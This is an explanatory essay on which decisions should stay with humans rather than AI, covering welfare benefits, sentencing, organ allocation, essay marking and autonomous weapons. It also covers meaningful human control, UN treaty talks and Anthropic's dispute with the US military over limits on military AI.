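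The defender's best answer is probably to reject the choice. If officials advised by the machine made as few mistakes as the machine alone, nobody would have to lose the benefit for the sake of a human decision. The Los Angeles experiment suggests this is possible for some tasks, although its reviewers were students who had time to check the AI's quotations. Employing officials to review cases also costs more than letting the machine decide, and a government could spend the difference on the benefit itself.

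### Mistakes that many people share

The table also doesn't show how the mistakes are distributed. The 800 human errors may come from many officials who were tired, rushed or prejudiced in different ways. The machine's 500 may all have one cause, such as a faulty rule for assessing casual workers' income.

This matters to people who reapply. Suppose all 800 people whom officials wrongly refused apply again, each to a different official, and the officials' mistakes are independent. Only 64 would be wrongly refused again. The machine would refuse the same 500 people every time. Real officials share training, forms and prejudices, so the actual number would be higher than 64, but a second official is still more likely to correct a mistake than a second run of the same program.

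A different program might not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that different kinds of AI models tended to make mistakes on the same items when grading answers. If decisions about people follow the same pattern, a job applicant could be rejected by every employer in town for the same bad reason, even if the employers used different software.

Michigan's unemployment agency showed how large a shared mistake can become. Between 2013 and 2015, its MiDAS system accused people of fraud in 40,195 claims without human involvement, and about 85 percent of those accusations were false. When officials worked with the system, about 44 percent were false. Huq notes that this is hardly better than flipping a coin, but it is also about half the rate of the algorithm alone. That difference is a problem for his claim that adding human review to an algorithm tends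 to produce more mistakes. He bases the claim on research, begun by the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, that compares clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. Those comparisons do not show what happens when someone checks a system as inaccurate as MiDAS. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists 30 disputes over algorithms in government benefits, including MiDAS, Robodebt and cases over medical and home care in Idaho and Arkansas.

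One advantage of shared mistakes is that an agency can correct them all at once. After the courts rejected Robodebt's averaging, the government could identify the people affected and refund them. Nobody can correct all at once the cases of 800 applicants whom different officials misjudged for different reasons. Researchers found the Los Angeles court's mistakes only by reading its files page by page. But someone has to look for the common cause of shared mistakes, and MiDAS ran for almost two years. A machine with a lower error rate is therefore a safer choice for an agency that audits it than for one that does not.

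### What accuracy leaves out

A high accuracy score can hide the mistakes that matter most. In the Los Angeles experiment, only 6 of 204 reviews involved a creditor who had failed to prove who owned the debt. A clerk who approved every case without opening it would have missed all six, yet still been right 97 percent of the time on this check. The students were right 88 percent of the time, the AI 92 percent, and the two together 93 percent. To compare the clerk with the others fairly, a court would have to decide how much worse it is to make someone pay a debt they may not owe than to ask a creditor for more evidence.

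The score also depends on what counts as a correct decision. In *InsClaimBench* (2026), AI models correctly judged whether an insurer should pay a claim in 74 to 80 percent of cases. When they also had to get the amount right, they succeeded in only 48 to 73 percent. For a disabled claimant, getting half the money owed may be nearly as bad as being refused.

Some mistakes do not appear in the data. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* explains that everyone can see the error when a judge releases a defendant who then disappears, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have come to court. The same is true when a bank refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it. Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate what the jailed defendants would have done by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. An agency that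 tests its software only against past outcomes may never count the people it treated too harshly.

Tests on complete files also don't measure whether a decision-maker notices when a file is incomplete. A researcher asked a man who processed unemployment claims in California why he kept referring questions to senior colleagues, and he replied that he had only been there 17 years. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), which tells the story, warns that language models tend to give confident answers whether or not the evidence justifies them. Someone who has lost her job may need a phone call about a missing letter more than a quick decision. Designers can build a system that asks for the letter, so this is a reason to test whether machines notice what is missing rather than to rule them out.

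The claim that the machine is better is therefore incomplete until someone says what it is better at and for whom. Humans are not necessarily more accurate. Officials can also hide harsh mistakes and misjudge incomplete files, and agencies have rarely measured how often they do.

Even a complete measure of accuracy would describe the average case, so it could miss how badly a rule fits an unusual person. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that whoever applies such a rule should consider how well it fits the individual, how uncertain it is and how much harm a mistake would do. A machine could meet much of this standard by passing uncertain or potentially harmful cases to a person. The proposal fits well with Huq's because it gives someone like Taylor a claim that an audit of the whole system would not provide.

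Other objections would remain however much the software improved. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that an AI judge would be undesirable even if it accurately predicted what a good human judge would decide, because its answer would come from correlations such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. This objection matters most where people expect a decision to rest on reasons, and less for a heating discount, which an old woman may be glad to receive however the decision was made.

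Posner, whose experiments favour the machine in some ways, still wants human judges. Law students, like the machine, apply rules more rigidly than judges do, and he asked his audience whether they would want students as judges. He especially wants a human to decide cases so close that either side could fairly win, to "flip the coin so we can argue about it". Neither answer would be more accurate in those cases, so a machine's better record is no reason to prefer it.

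## How can we tell which tasks to reserve for humans?

A reserved task stays with people even when a machine does it well, so a test for choosing such tasks must be based on more than how often the machine is wrong. Writers have proposed several tests since the 1970s. Most would reserve sentencing for humans, but they conflict over organ transplants, school essays and welfare. Applying the tests to the parts of a task, rather than the whole, resolves some of the conflict.

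### From Weizenbaum to Leo XIV

In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum distinguished what computers can do from what they ought to do. He accepted that they could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and might get some right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, an article about his chatbot). In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), a reply to a critic, he repeated that he saw no way to put a limit on how intelligent a computer could become.

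The Stanford computer scientist Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, drew two rules from the book: computer scientists should not build anything that substitutes for "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love", or anything with irreversible side effects that cannot be entirely foreseen. Buchanan objected that the second rule would block almost any research worth doing, including work on energy and transport. One of Weizenbaum's examples supports the objection. According to the education researcher Stephen Downes, Weizenbaum wanted to rule out automatic speech recognition. He had good reason to fear that governments would use it for surveillance, but a ban would also have denied dictation to people who cannot type.

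The rule about respect and understanding has lasted better. Weizenbaum applied it to psychotherapy, which he thought machines should not provide even if they "cured" people. He noted that lobotomy also "cured" certain disorders but did terrible harm. He feared that patients of a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects. Participants in the Therabot trial rated the chatbot highly, which suggests they did not react that way. But eight weeks is too short to test his larger worry that machine therapy would slowly change what a whole culture thinks a human being is.

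The legal scholar Frank Pasquale proposed four "new laws of robotics" in a 2020 book. The most relevant is that AI should complement professionals, not replace them, though he would let machines take over dangerous or degrading work. Under this rule, a school could give a teacher software that finds common mistakes but could not replace the teacher with it. The rule is easy to apply to doctors and teachers but harder to apply to welfare clerks, whose job many people would not call a profession even though their decisions can matter as much as a doctor's.

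Governments have endorsed a rule based on how serious a decision is. *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (AlgorithmWatch, 2021) reports that the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the recommendation in November 2021. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute includes the principle that, "as a rule", people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. This wording allows exceptions, and some are necessary. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and gives a shock by itself, because the patient could die while a doctor was deciding. The doctor and patient agreed to this when they chose the implant.

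Leo XIV goes further in *Magnifica Humanitas*. He holds that it is not permissible to entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems, because moral judgement requires conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person. The passage is about war, but its wording would also cover a prison sentence or an amputation. He is less absolute about employment, credit, public services and people's reputations, where he warns against *fully* delegating decisions to systems that lack mercy and the hope that people can change. He also demands clear responsibility, so a bank that followed him could use software to assess loans if a named person answered for the refusals and applicants could challenge them.

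### Five grounds for reserving a task

These proposals, and some more recent ones, rest on five different grounds.

The irreversibility rule is that a person should decide whenever a mistake could do serious harm that nobody can undo. Applying it means considering the person affected as well as the decision. The Australian health department can correct a wrong funding level next year, but a man with advanced motor neurone disease may not live to benefit. A healthier applicant with the same wrong score could lose only some money and time.

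Irreversibility alone is not a reason to choose a human. Avoiding mistakes matters more when nobody can undo them, so a machine that makes fewer mistakes is the better choice unless there is some other reason to prefer a person. People may have a claim to a decision-maker who can answer for the result, for example, or a person may catch errors the machine misses. Kozlovski also rejects high stakes as a test, noting that people already let software trade stocks, drive cars and decide who gets a bank loan. High stakes seem a better guide to how much checking a decision needs than to who should make it.

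A different approach is to reserve judgements of value. Robbins (2025), in *What machines shouldn’t do*, argues that designers need to decide which outputs are appropriate for a machine before they ask how humans can control it. His rule is that machines should never produce evaluations. A program may report that a scan shows a tumour, but not that a job applicant is a good person. He gives four reasons:

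- Nobody can measure how effective a machine is at evaluating.
- Machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires.
- Machines that evaluated would be in a position to change human values.
- People judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, which current AI cannot supply.

The point about measurement is strong. No test can show that someone really was a good person in the way that a biopsy can show whether a program was right about a tumour. But this also applies to human judges of character, so the point about moral agency is needed to explain why humans may go on judging it. The claim about considerations may not last, since current language models readily give reasons, though these may be rationalizations. The danger to human values, by contrast, grows as machines improve. If the same software marked every essay in a country and rewarded a certain style, pupils and teachers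 might gradually come to see that style as good writing.

Robbins's rule is difficult to apply because many outputs that look like facts contain values. A funding level for home care, for example, depends on someone's judgement of how much help a decent life requires. Kozlovski's test is narrower, since he would reserve only hard choices, in which no option is best. Software can give a blank exam paper no marks without shaping anyone's values. But someone must first recognise which choices are hard, and if a machine does this, it may mistake a hard choice for an easy one and settle it.

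Some tasks matter partly because a human is present. *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (Jadad, 2026) uses the term "Pure Human" for situations in which involving AI would make the outcome worse. Its examples include a doctor discussing irreversible options with a cancer patient, and a chief executive facing the workers of a plant she has decided to close. The paper's opposite extreme is tasks that human involvement would make worse, such as stopping a cyberattack that moves faster than people can react.

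Jadad offers a way of thinking that no experiments support, and "worse" must be defined before anyone can use his test. A more usable rule would be that a person should carry out a task if the recipient reasonably values having a person there. AI could still help with earlier steps. For example, a doctor can use software to estimate a patient's chances, then sit down with her and explain them. But recipients differ in what they want, and the Swiss woman who preferred a robot to bathe her valued the absence of people. In many cases, the rule therefore supports a right to opt out of the machine more than a ban on it.

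Another ground for reserving decisions for humans is public authority. Under this rule, when the state uses its power against someone, an official who answers to the public should make the decision. Leo XIV fears that if an algorithm in practice selects who is worthy, political responsibility disappears along with empathy. He adds that empathy can be simulated, which makes responsibility the stronger reason. Officials may also object to cruel rules, as Susienka argues. The rule makes more sense for consequential decisions, such as those that take away someone's liberty, home or income. It is too broad if it covers every use of state power, since few drivers want an official to reflect on each parking fine, as long as they can dispute it.

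### Tasks that are worth doing

The last ground for reserving a task is its effect on the person who does it. People may want to keep work that they enjoy, that uses their skills or that helps make them who they are. Weizenbaum thought that practitioners could be harmed along with their patients. He described surgeons who, after years of seeing patients mainly as bodies to cut and sew, come to see everyone that way, including themselves.

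The best evidence on which tasks workers want to keep is *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford survey of 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that people do on computers. After considering whether they enjoyed a task and whether they feared losing their jobs, workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to do it completely.

The average rating was above the middle of the scale for 46.1 percent of tasks. Only about 7 percent of tasks averaged 4 or more, and about 6 percent averaged 2 or less. When workers at least moderately favoured automating a task, their most common reason, given in 69 percent of cases, was to free time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, just 17.1 percent of tasks had an average rating above the middle. One worker there wanted help with tedious parts of the workflow but "no content creation".

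Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, but the correlation was weak, at −0.28. Many wanted to share their work with AI, and an equal partnership was the most common preference in 47 of the 104 occupations. For 47.5 percent of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary. Companies seem to pay little attention to these wishes. When the researchers matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the surveyed tasks, 41 percent of the matches were with tasks that workers had less desire to automate.

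The work AI affects may be the work people like. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 workers about 171 tasks. Workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI with creativity, happiness and freedom, and less exposed tasks with personal contact and relationships. "Exposed" means AI could plausibly do the task or speed it up considerably, so these workers will not necessarily lose what they enjoy. A designer might use AI to try out more ideas, or spend her days correcting its drawings.

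These surveys can help an employer decide what to automate, but they cannot show which decisions about other people to reserve for humans. The Stanford study's database, for example, includes the task of approving or rejecting loans. A bank manager may want to hand over the rejections, but nobody surveyed the applicants. Similarly, a judge who enjoys sentencing should not keep the task for that reason. A task's worth to the worker should count most when the task affects few other people, as in much art and craft, and least when somebody's liberty or income depends on it.

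### Six cases

The table shows how far each ground supports reserving six tasks for humans.

| Task | Mistakes are irreversible | It requires value judgements | Human presence matters | It uses public authority | It is worth doing for the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granting a benefit | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, in the applicant's favour | Rarely |
| Refusing a benefit | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Rarely |
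| Sentencing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Allocating an organ | Yes | Yes, in setting the policy | Rarely | Often | Rarely |
| Marking an essay | Rarely | Yes | Sometimes | In public exams | Sometimes |
| Telling a family of a death | Partly | Rarely | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes |

The case for reserving a task for humans is clearest in sentencing. A prisoner cannot get back the years he has lost, the judge has to weigh punishment against mercy, and the state is using one of its greatest powers. The value judgements concern individual offenders, so a parliament cannot make them all in advance. A court could still use AI to find similar cases or flag unusually harsh sentences for the judge.

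The tests diverge more sharply on organ allocation. A patient who does not get a liver may die, so Leo XIV's rule and UNESCO's principle both seem to forbid leaving the choice to AI. Yet in the United States a computer already ranks the patients for each donated organ, using criteria that people have set, and transplant teams accept or decline the offers. Few people think it would be more dignified for a surgeon to choose between two patients using her own judgement. The value judgement lies in deciding how much weight to give to urgency, waiting time and expected benefit. Once people have decided that, applying the weights is mostly arithmetic. If the software derived its own weights from past data, it would be making the value judgement too, and Robbins's objection would apply.

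Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. A surgeon who has to choose between two dying patients may feel guilty whatever she does, and a machine could spare her that by making the choice. The family of the patient who dies may still want someone to answer for the result. The body that set the machine's criteria could explain them to the family, and no surgeon would have to feel guilty for choosing.

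For essays, the rules conflict in the opposite direction. A bad mark for homework does little lasting harm, so rules about high stakes would allow a machine to give it, but Robbins's rule would not, because a mark is an evaluation. Researchers can check how often a program agrees with experienced teachers, but agreement does not prove that either is right. Robbins's rule seems too strict for practice essays, since a pupil who gets comments on ten drafts may learn more than one who waits two weeks for comments on a single draft. It is more persuasive for a final exam that decides whether a pupil can go to university. A teacher who never reads her pupils' essays also loses a good way of finding out what they have misunderstood.

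Telling a family that someone has died is among the clearest cases of a task to reserve for humans, because the family needs someone to stay with them, answer questions and share the moment. This holds even though many doctors would probably be glad to avoid the conversation. Tests based only on the stakes or the difficulty of a judgement would not identify this task, because it hardly involves a decision. The life-and-death rule does not apply either, since the person has already died, and a machine could easily compose an accurate and tactful message.

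The six cases suggest asking which part of a task each ground concerns, because requiring every ground before reserving a task would leave little but sentencing to humans, while accepting any one ground would reserve almost everything. In organ allocation, people would set the criteria and speak to the patients, and software would do the ranking. In home care, people would decide what standard of living to guarantee, software could suggest a funding level, and an assessor who had met the applicant could change it.

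### Could AI grant but not refuse?

The reasons for reserving decisions for humans apply more strongly to refusing a benefit than to granting one. An agency could let software approve applications by itself and pass every other case to an official. Applicants don't need mercy when they are getting what they asked for, and a mistaken payment loses the agency some money, whereas a mistaken refusal may leave someone unable to buy food.

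The arrangement could also give officials more time for difficult cases. Suppose an office receives 10,000 applications and its officials have ten minutes for each. If software approves 8,000, the officials can spend fifty minutes on each of the other 2,000 without extra staff. Most applicants get a quick decision and the rest get a more careful one, which partly answers the argument for automation.

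The main danger is automation bias. Officials will know that the software did not approve any of the cases they review, so they could read "not yet approved" as "probably not entitled". The agency could reduce the problem by mixing in some cases that the software would have approved, without telling officials which ones. It would also need to check who has to wait. If the software approves only people with steady jobs and simple family circumstances, everyone else will face a slower and more intrusive process, even if they are equally entitled.

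The rule must define "granting" carefully. The funding level that Australia's tool gave people was a grant in a sense, but someone who needs forty hours of help and gets fifteen has been refused most of her request. Software should therefore be allowed to approve only the full amount a person has claimed or could be entitled to. Repayment demands harmed Robodebt's victims, and a mistaken payment can do similar harm if the agency later demands the money back. So an agency that uses automatic approval should bear the cost of its mistakes unless the applicant lied.

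A rule that lets software grant requests but not refuse them can't work when supply is fixed. Giving a kidney, a job or a university place to one person means withholding it from another. The rule can also go wrong when a favourable decision puts someone else at risk. Software that could release defendants on bail but never jail them might free a man who then attacks his former partner. The rule suits welfare payments, tax refunds and the clearing of old criminal records much better than courts or transplants.

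### Who should draw the line?

Organizations often decide for themselves which tasks to reserve for humans. *When Should Algorithms Resign?* (Bhatt and Sargeant, 2024) proposes that they build limits into their AI systems. A system could withhold its prediction when it is very uncertain, or give more help to junior doctors than to senior ones. A law firm could allow AI for internal research but not for advising clients. Such limits are sensible, and a hospital probably knows better than a parliament when its software is unreliable. But a limit that depends on uncertainty will restrict AI less as the software improves, so it does not reserve any task for humans. An organization that saves money through automation also has a reason to set limits that favour itself.

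Weizenbaum thought people need no expert guidance on moral questions, including which tasks to reserve for humans, and should have the courage to refuse when an inner voice tells them that something is wrong. Buchanan replied that hearing someone has consulted his conscience is not very reassuring, because nobody else knows what it tells him. He wanted scientists to give reasons that the public and its representatives could examine. Buchanan is right about decisions that affect other people. A programmer's conscience may stop her from building a system for judging people, but those people cannot question her conscience or rely on the next programmer to share it.

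Leo XIV would give a larger role to communities. He argues that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people decide what its morality is, and that the people affected should help make the choices instead of supervising them afterwards. Parliaments are the obvious place to set the general rules, and some have already reserved certain decisions for humans by law. Local bodies could decide smaller matters, such as whether a school's teachers should mark all essays themselves.

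Majority votes have a weakness here, however, because most voters will never be prisoners, asylum seekers or long-term claimants, and they might choose cheap machines for those groups while keeping human doctors and teachers for themselves. Before a government automates a decision, it should consult the people who are subject to it, including those it has refused. It would also help to ask voters whether they would accept the same system for decisions about their own pension or child.

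## May a machine decide to kill?

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action (*Warfare*, 2026). *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) similarly describes weapons that work without "contemporaneous human input". Suppose an officer sends a drone to circle over ten square kilometres of farmland for an hour and attack any tank it recognizes. She has chosen the type of target, the area and the time, but she may not know which tank the drone will hit, or exactly when and where, as *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out.

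The US Air Force divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) counts a weapon as autonomous if it carries out the targeting or engaging step without direct human control. An armed drone that flies itself but fires only on a remote pilot's command is therefore not autonomous. A landmine contains no AI, but it comes close to being autonomous because it kills whoever steps on it.

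### The dignity argument

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, asks whether machines should kill people even if they could do all this as well as soldiers. Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, was the United Nations' expert on unlawful killings from 2010 to 2016. He and the philosopher Peter Asaro both answer no, for much the same reasons:

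1. An enemy whom soldiers may lawfully kill still has inherent dignity, so they owe him recognition respect.
2. A killing shows this respect only if someone able to grasp the value of a life has considered the particular case and decided that killing is necessary.
3. A machine cannot grasp the value of a life.
4. The person who activates an autonomous weapon does not make that decision either, because she does not know whom it will kill or in what circumstances.
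5. Killing by an autonomous weapon therefore wrongs the victim, even when the target is lawful.

This resembles Susienka's argument about judges, except that here the law already allows soldiers to kill the person. Heyns holds that such a person has lost his protection from attack but not his other rights.

Heyns compares autonomous weapons with a mandatory death penalty to explain why someone must consider each case. Human rights bodies object when a legislature orders death for everyone who meets certain criteria, because no judge can then consider whether a particular defendant should die. People who program a weapon also decide in advance, and in the abstract, who will die. Heyns also cites a 2006 case in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down. This case is less similar to autonomous weapons, because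 the minister would have decided on the day, about a particular plane. It supports the view that saving more lives does not always justify killing, but not the view that a human decision makes a killing respectful.

Asaro argues that the laws of war themselves require human judgement. A civilian who takes part in the fighting loses protection from attack. Under Red Cross guidance, an act counts as taking part if it is likely to cause enough harm, would cause that harm directly and is meant to help one side against the other. A soldier who sees a farmer digging beside a road at night has to judge whether the digging meets these conditions. Asaro also argues that a general can delegate the authority to kill to a private only because the private is responsible for how he uses it. A machine is not responsible for anything, so nobody can delegate that authority to it.

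Heyns also values the chance of mercy. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came across a badly damaged American bomber and could have earned a medal by shooting it down. He escorted it to safety instead. Heyns accepts that most people killed in modern wars have no real chance to appeal to the enemy's humanity, but he thinks autonomous weapons would take away even the hope of doing so.

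### Do bombs and frightened soldiers show more respect?

Humans often kill without thinking about the particular victim. An artillery crew firing at a map reference does not consider anyone individually, and a terrified nineteen-year-old who shoots at movement in a doorway is barely thinking at all.

Birnbacher's *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* (2016) ties dignity to a short list of basic rights, such as a minimum quality of life and freedom from severe humiliation. According to Sharkey's *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018), Birnbacher agrees that autonomous weapons could violate the dignity of civilians by making them live in constant dread, but thinks remote-controlled missiles could too. He denies that it is demeaning in itself for a machine to make the decision to kill.

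Birnbacher excludes soldiers from the dignity argument because they know what war involves. Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, shares many of his doubts about the argument but rejects this exclusion. An enemy may lawfully kill soldiers but still wrongs them by using treachery or causing unnecessary suffering. Any answer to the dignity argument must therefore cover soldiers as well as civilians.

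Heyns replies that some humans fail to appreciate the value of life, but machines by their nature never can. The frightened soldier could have held his fire. This reply works less well for the artillery shell, which kills whoever is there when it lands.

Robert Sparrow, whose criticism of care robots appeared earlier, gives the example of an officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away, probably without knowing whom she will kill. If she can still treat her victims as persons, so can an officer who launches an autonomous weapon, because the weapon is simply that officer's means of killing.

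Sparrow nevertheless supports a ban, based on shared conventions. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime, even though it causes the dead man no pain, because people see it as contempt for his humanity. Sparrow thinks most people see sending a robot to kill someone in a similar way, and that this is enough to make it disrespectful.

The comparison with bombs does not refute his version, since conventions can treat similar weapons differently. But his version depends on what people happen to believe, so it needs good evidence about public opinion, and the disrespect might fade if people got used to the weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) asked people in nine countries whether they agreed, for example, that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. These questions did not mention how many civilians the weapons would harm, so they cannot show whether people would still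 object to a weapon that harmed fewer.

*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* describes a general problem for opponents, who have struggled to agree on a feature that all autonomous weapons have, no other weapon has, and is always incompatible with dignity. If dignity requires a person to consider each victim, most artillery fire is wrong too. If it only requires a person to choose the area and the type of target, the officer who sent the drone over the farmland has met that requirement. Heyns and Asaro could accept that their argument also condemns landmines, which already make many people uneasy, but they do not mean to condemn most modern warfare.

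Zając concludes that the argument from mercy is the only dignity argument that is both valid and distinct from other objections, and that it does not justify a ban. Soldiers sometimes spare people whom the law allows them to kill, as Stigler did, but they also kill prisoners out of revenge. Machines that always followed the law would do neither, and nobody knows whether more or fewer people would die overall.

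### What if the machine spares more civilians?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack those laws forbid. A robot feels no fear or desire for revenge, and an army can risk losing it, so it could wait for a clearer view where a soldier might shoot first. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq in which only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that all non-combatants deserved to be treated with dignity and respect.

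Suppose human troops would kill 30 civilians while capturing a town and autonomous weapons would kill 20. The ten people who would survive only if autonomous weapons were used have inherent dignity too. If human troops were sent instead, it would be hard to justify those ten deaths to the families by saying that enemy soldiers were entitled to a more respectful death.

Heyns responds that human rights law forbids torture even when it would save lives. But he is assuming what he needs to prove. Almost nobody doubts that torture wrongs its victim, but people disagree about whether an autonomous weapon wrongs a soldier whom the enemy is allowed to kill anyway.

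Asaro's more practical reply is that if software can tell civilians from combatants better than soldiers can, an army can use it to advise the soldiers and let them decide whether to fire. Soldiers who control their weapons from a safe distance also have less reason to panic. The army would then get much of the accuracy without giving up the human decision. But this works only if soldiers have time to decide and can communicate with the weapon, and the enemy may jam the signal.

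Sparrow questions Arkin's comparison with human soldiers. He argues that an army owes civilians full compliance with the law, so it cannot excuse negligent killing by pointing out that other armies are more negligent. He also argues that civilians do not consent to being attacked by robots just because they would rather face robots than frightened troops, since they did nothing to deserve either threat. He is right about consent, but if the army is going to attack anyway, the civilians' preference is still a good reason to use the less dangerous weapon.

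The advantage Arkin hopes for probably depends on where the fighting happens. Sparrow thinks machines can identify submarines, aircraft and tanks within a defined area much more reliably than they can pick out combatants in a city. Even at sea, a machine might not detect that a crew was trying to surrender.

Greater precision could also benefit the people the weapon is meant to kill. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* suggests weapons that kill at once might be better for dignity than those that leave people to die slowly. However, a missile is equally precise whether a person or a machine decides to fire it.

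### Other arguments for a ban

Amanda Sharkey supports a ban but considers dignity "not the most compelling" reason for it, because people disagree about what the word means and many other weapons offend against dignity too. She finds the technical limits of machines a stronger reason. A robot might fail to recognize that insurgents are burying their dead, or that the armed figures in front of it are children forced to carry rifles. In 2018 she saw no good reason to expect that programming or training could give machines the necessary moral understanding. AI has since become much better at interpreting such scenes, so this argument is now weaker.

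*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* argues that campaigners should put dignity first, because an objection based on accuracy invites a technical solution and suggests that using the weapons against soldiers is acceptable as long as civilians are unharmed.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Human Dignity* argues that people who delegate the decision to kill to machines violate the dignity of the living, not of those killed. This is a version of Susienka's argument from the decider's own dignity. It avoids the comparison with bombs, but it is a poor reason to reject a machine that would spare more civilians.

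Sharkey also describes arguments that would hold even if the weapons were accurate. Leaders may go to war more readily when few of their own soldiers will die, though this also applies to remotely piloted drones. Opposing systems may interact in ways nobody predicted and speed up a conflict. That danger grows when no person has to approve the next attack, so it is a better reason to single out autonomous weapons.

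### Approving, limiting or aborting an attack

Many critics would accept some autonomy if people kept "meaningful human control", a standard that the British organization Article 36 proposed. People disagree about whether this requires a person to approve each strike, set limits before the weapon is activated, or watch the weapon and be able to abort an attack.

Asaro argues that a human must decide on every use of lethal force. That person must also have training, enough information and time to think, and must be accountable for the result. He warns that someone who presses a button to confirm targets as they stream across a screen may be no better than an automaton, and automation bias makes this more likely. Leo XIV's rule against entrusting lethal decisions to machines also seems to require human approval of each strike.

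Limits set in advance can be loose or tight. Heyns imagines a military commander in a building with several civilians. Bombing the building might be lawful but would kill everyone inside. A weapon that could enter and attack only the commander might spare the civilians. Heyns thinks such a weapon could be under meaningful human control, because a person has identified the target and the weapon acts soon afterwards in a confined space. The officer's drone over the farmland has looser limits. During its hour in the air, a tank crew might surrender or a family might take shelter beside a tank. A landmine has no time limit and may kill a child decades after the war.

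If a supervisor can only abort attacks, the machine decides unless she intervenes. Heyns would accept this arrangement in some cases, but only if the attack is slow enough for a person to stop it. If one supervisor watched 40 drones and each selected a target every ten minutes, she would have 15 seconds for each decision, with no breaks.

Approval is the only one of the three standards that ensures a person has considered each attack, which Asaro argues is necessary. But tight limits may do more to protect civilians. A weapon that can operate for only twenty minutes, in a stretch of sea without fishing boats, is probably safer than one whose operator approves targets in a crowded city from blurred video. An army could combine the standards, for instance by limiting the area and requiring approval for any attack on a person.

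An army that buys a weapon for use within tight limits can later loosen those limits. Heyns compares such weapons to landmines, which an army could conceivably use lawfully in a particular case, but which are so open to misuse that he thinks states should ban them. He also wants people to keep control over the overall role of algorithms in war, as well as over each attack.

### What have states agreed?

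The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with them. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, blinding lasers and other arms. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a binding treaty by 2026 (Human Rights Watch, *Protect Humanity from Killer Robots*, 2023).

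States did not meet that deadline. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

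Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. In the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, 163 states had supported a resolution in October calling for negotiations. A treaty made there could go further, but it would not bind countries that refused to join.

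According to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the experts' group has already set out "elements for an instrument" in a final report, which gives them some material to start from. The Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. These rules would meet much of Heyns's objection, which concerns force against human beings, but would still let a ship defend itself automatically against incoming missiles.

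When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024, the United States and China affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty and provides no way to check that either country complies. It also does not mention software that might warn a president of an attack with only minutes to respond. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. His case is a good argument for human control, but the argument is based on machine error rather than dignity.

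### Anthropic and the US military

The US military and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are in a dispute over who may set limits on military AI. Anthropic's contract terms ruled out using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using it for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

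In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic had not objected to all military use. In late March the Pentagon was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

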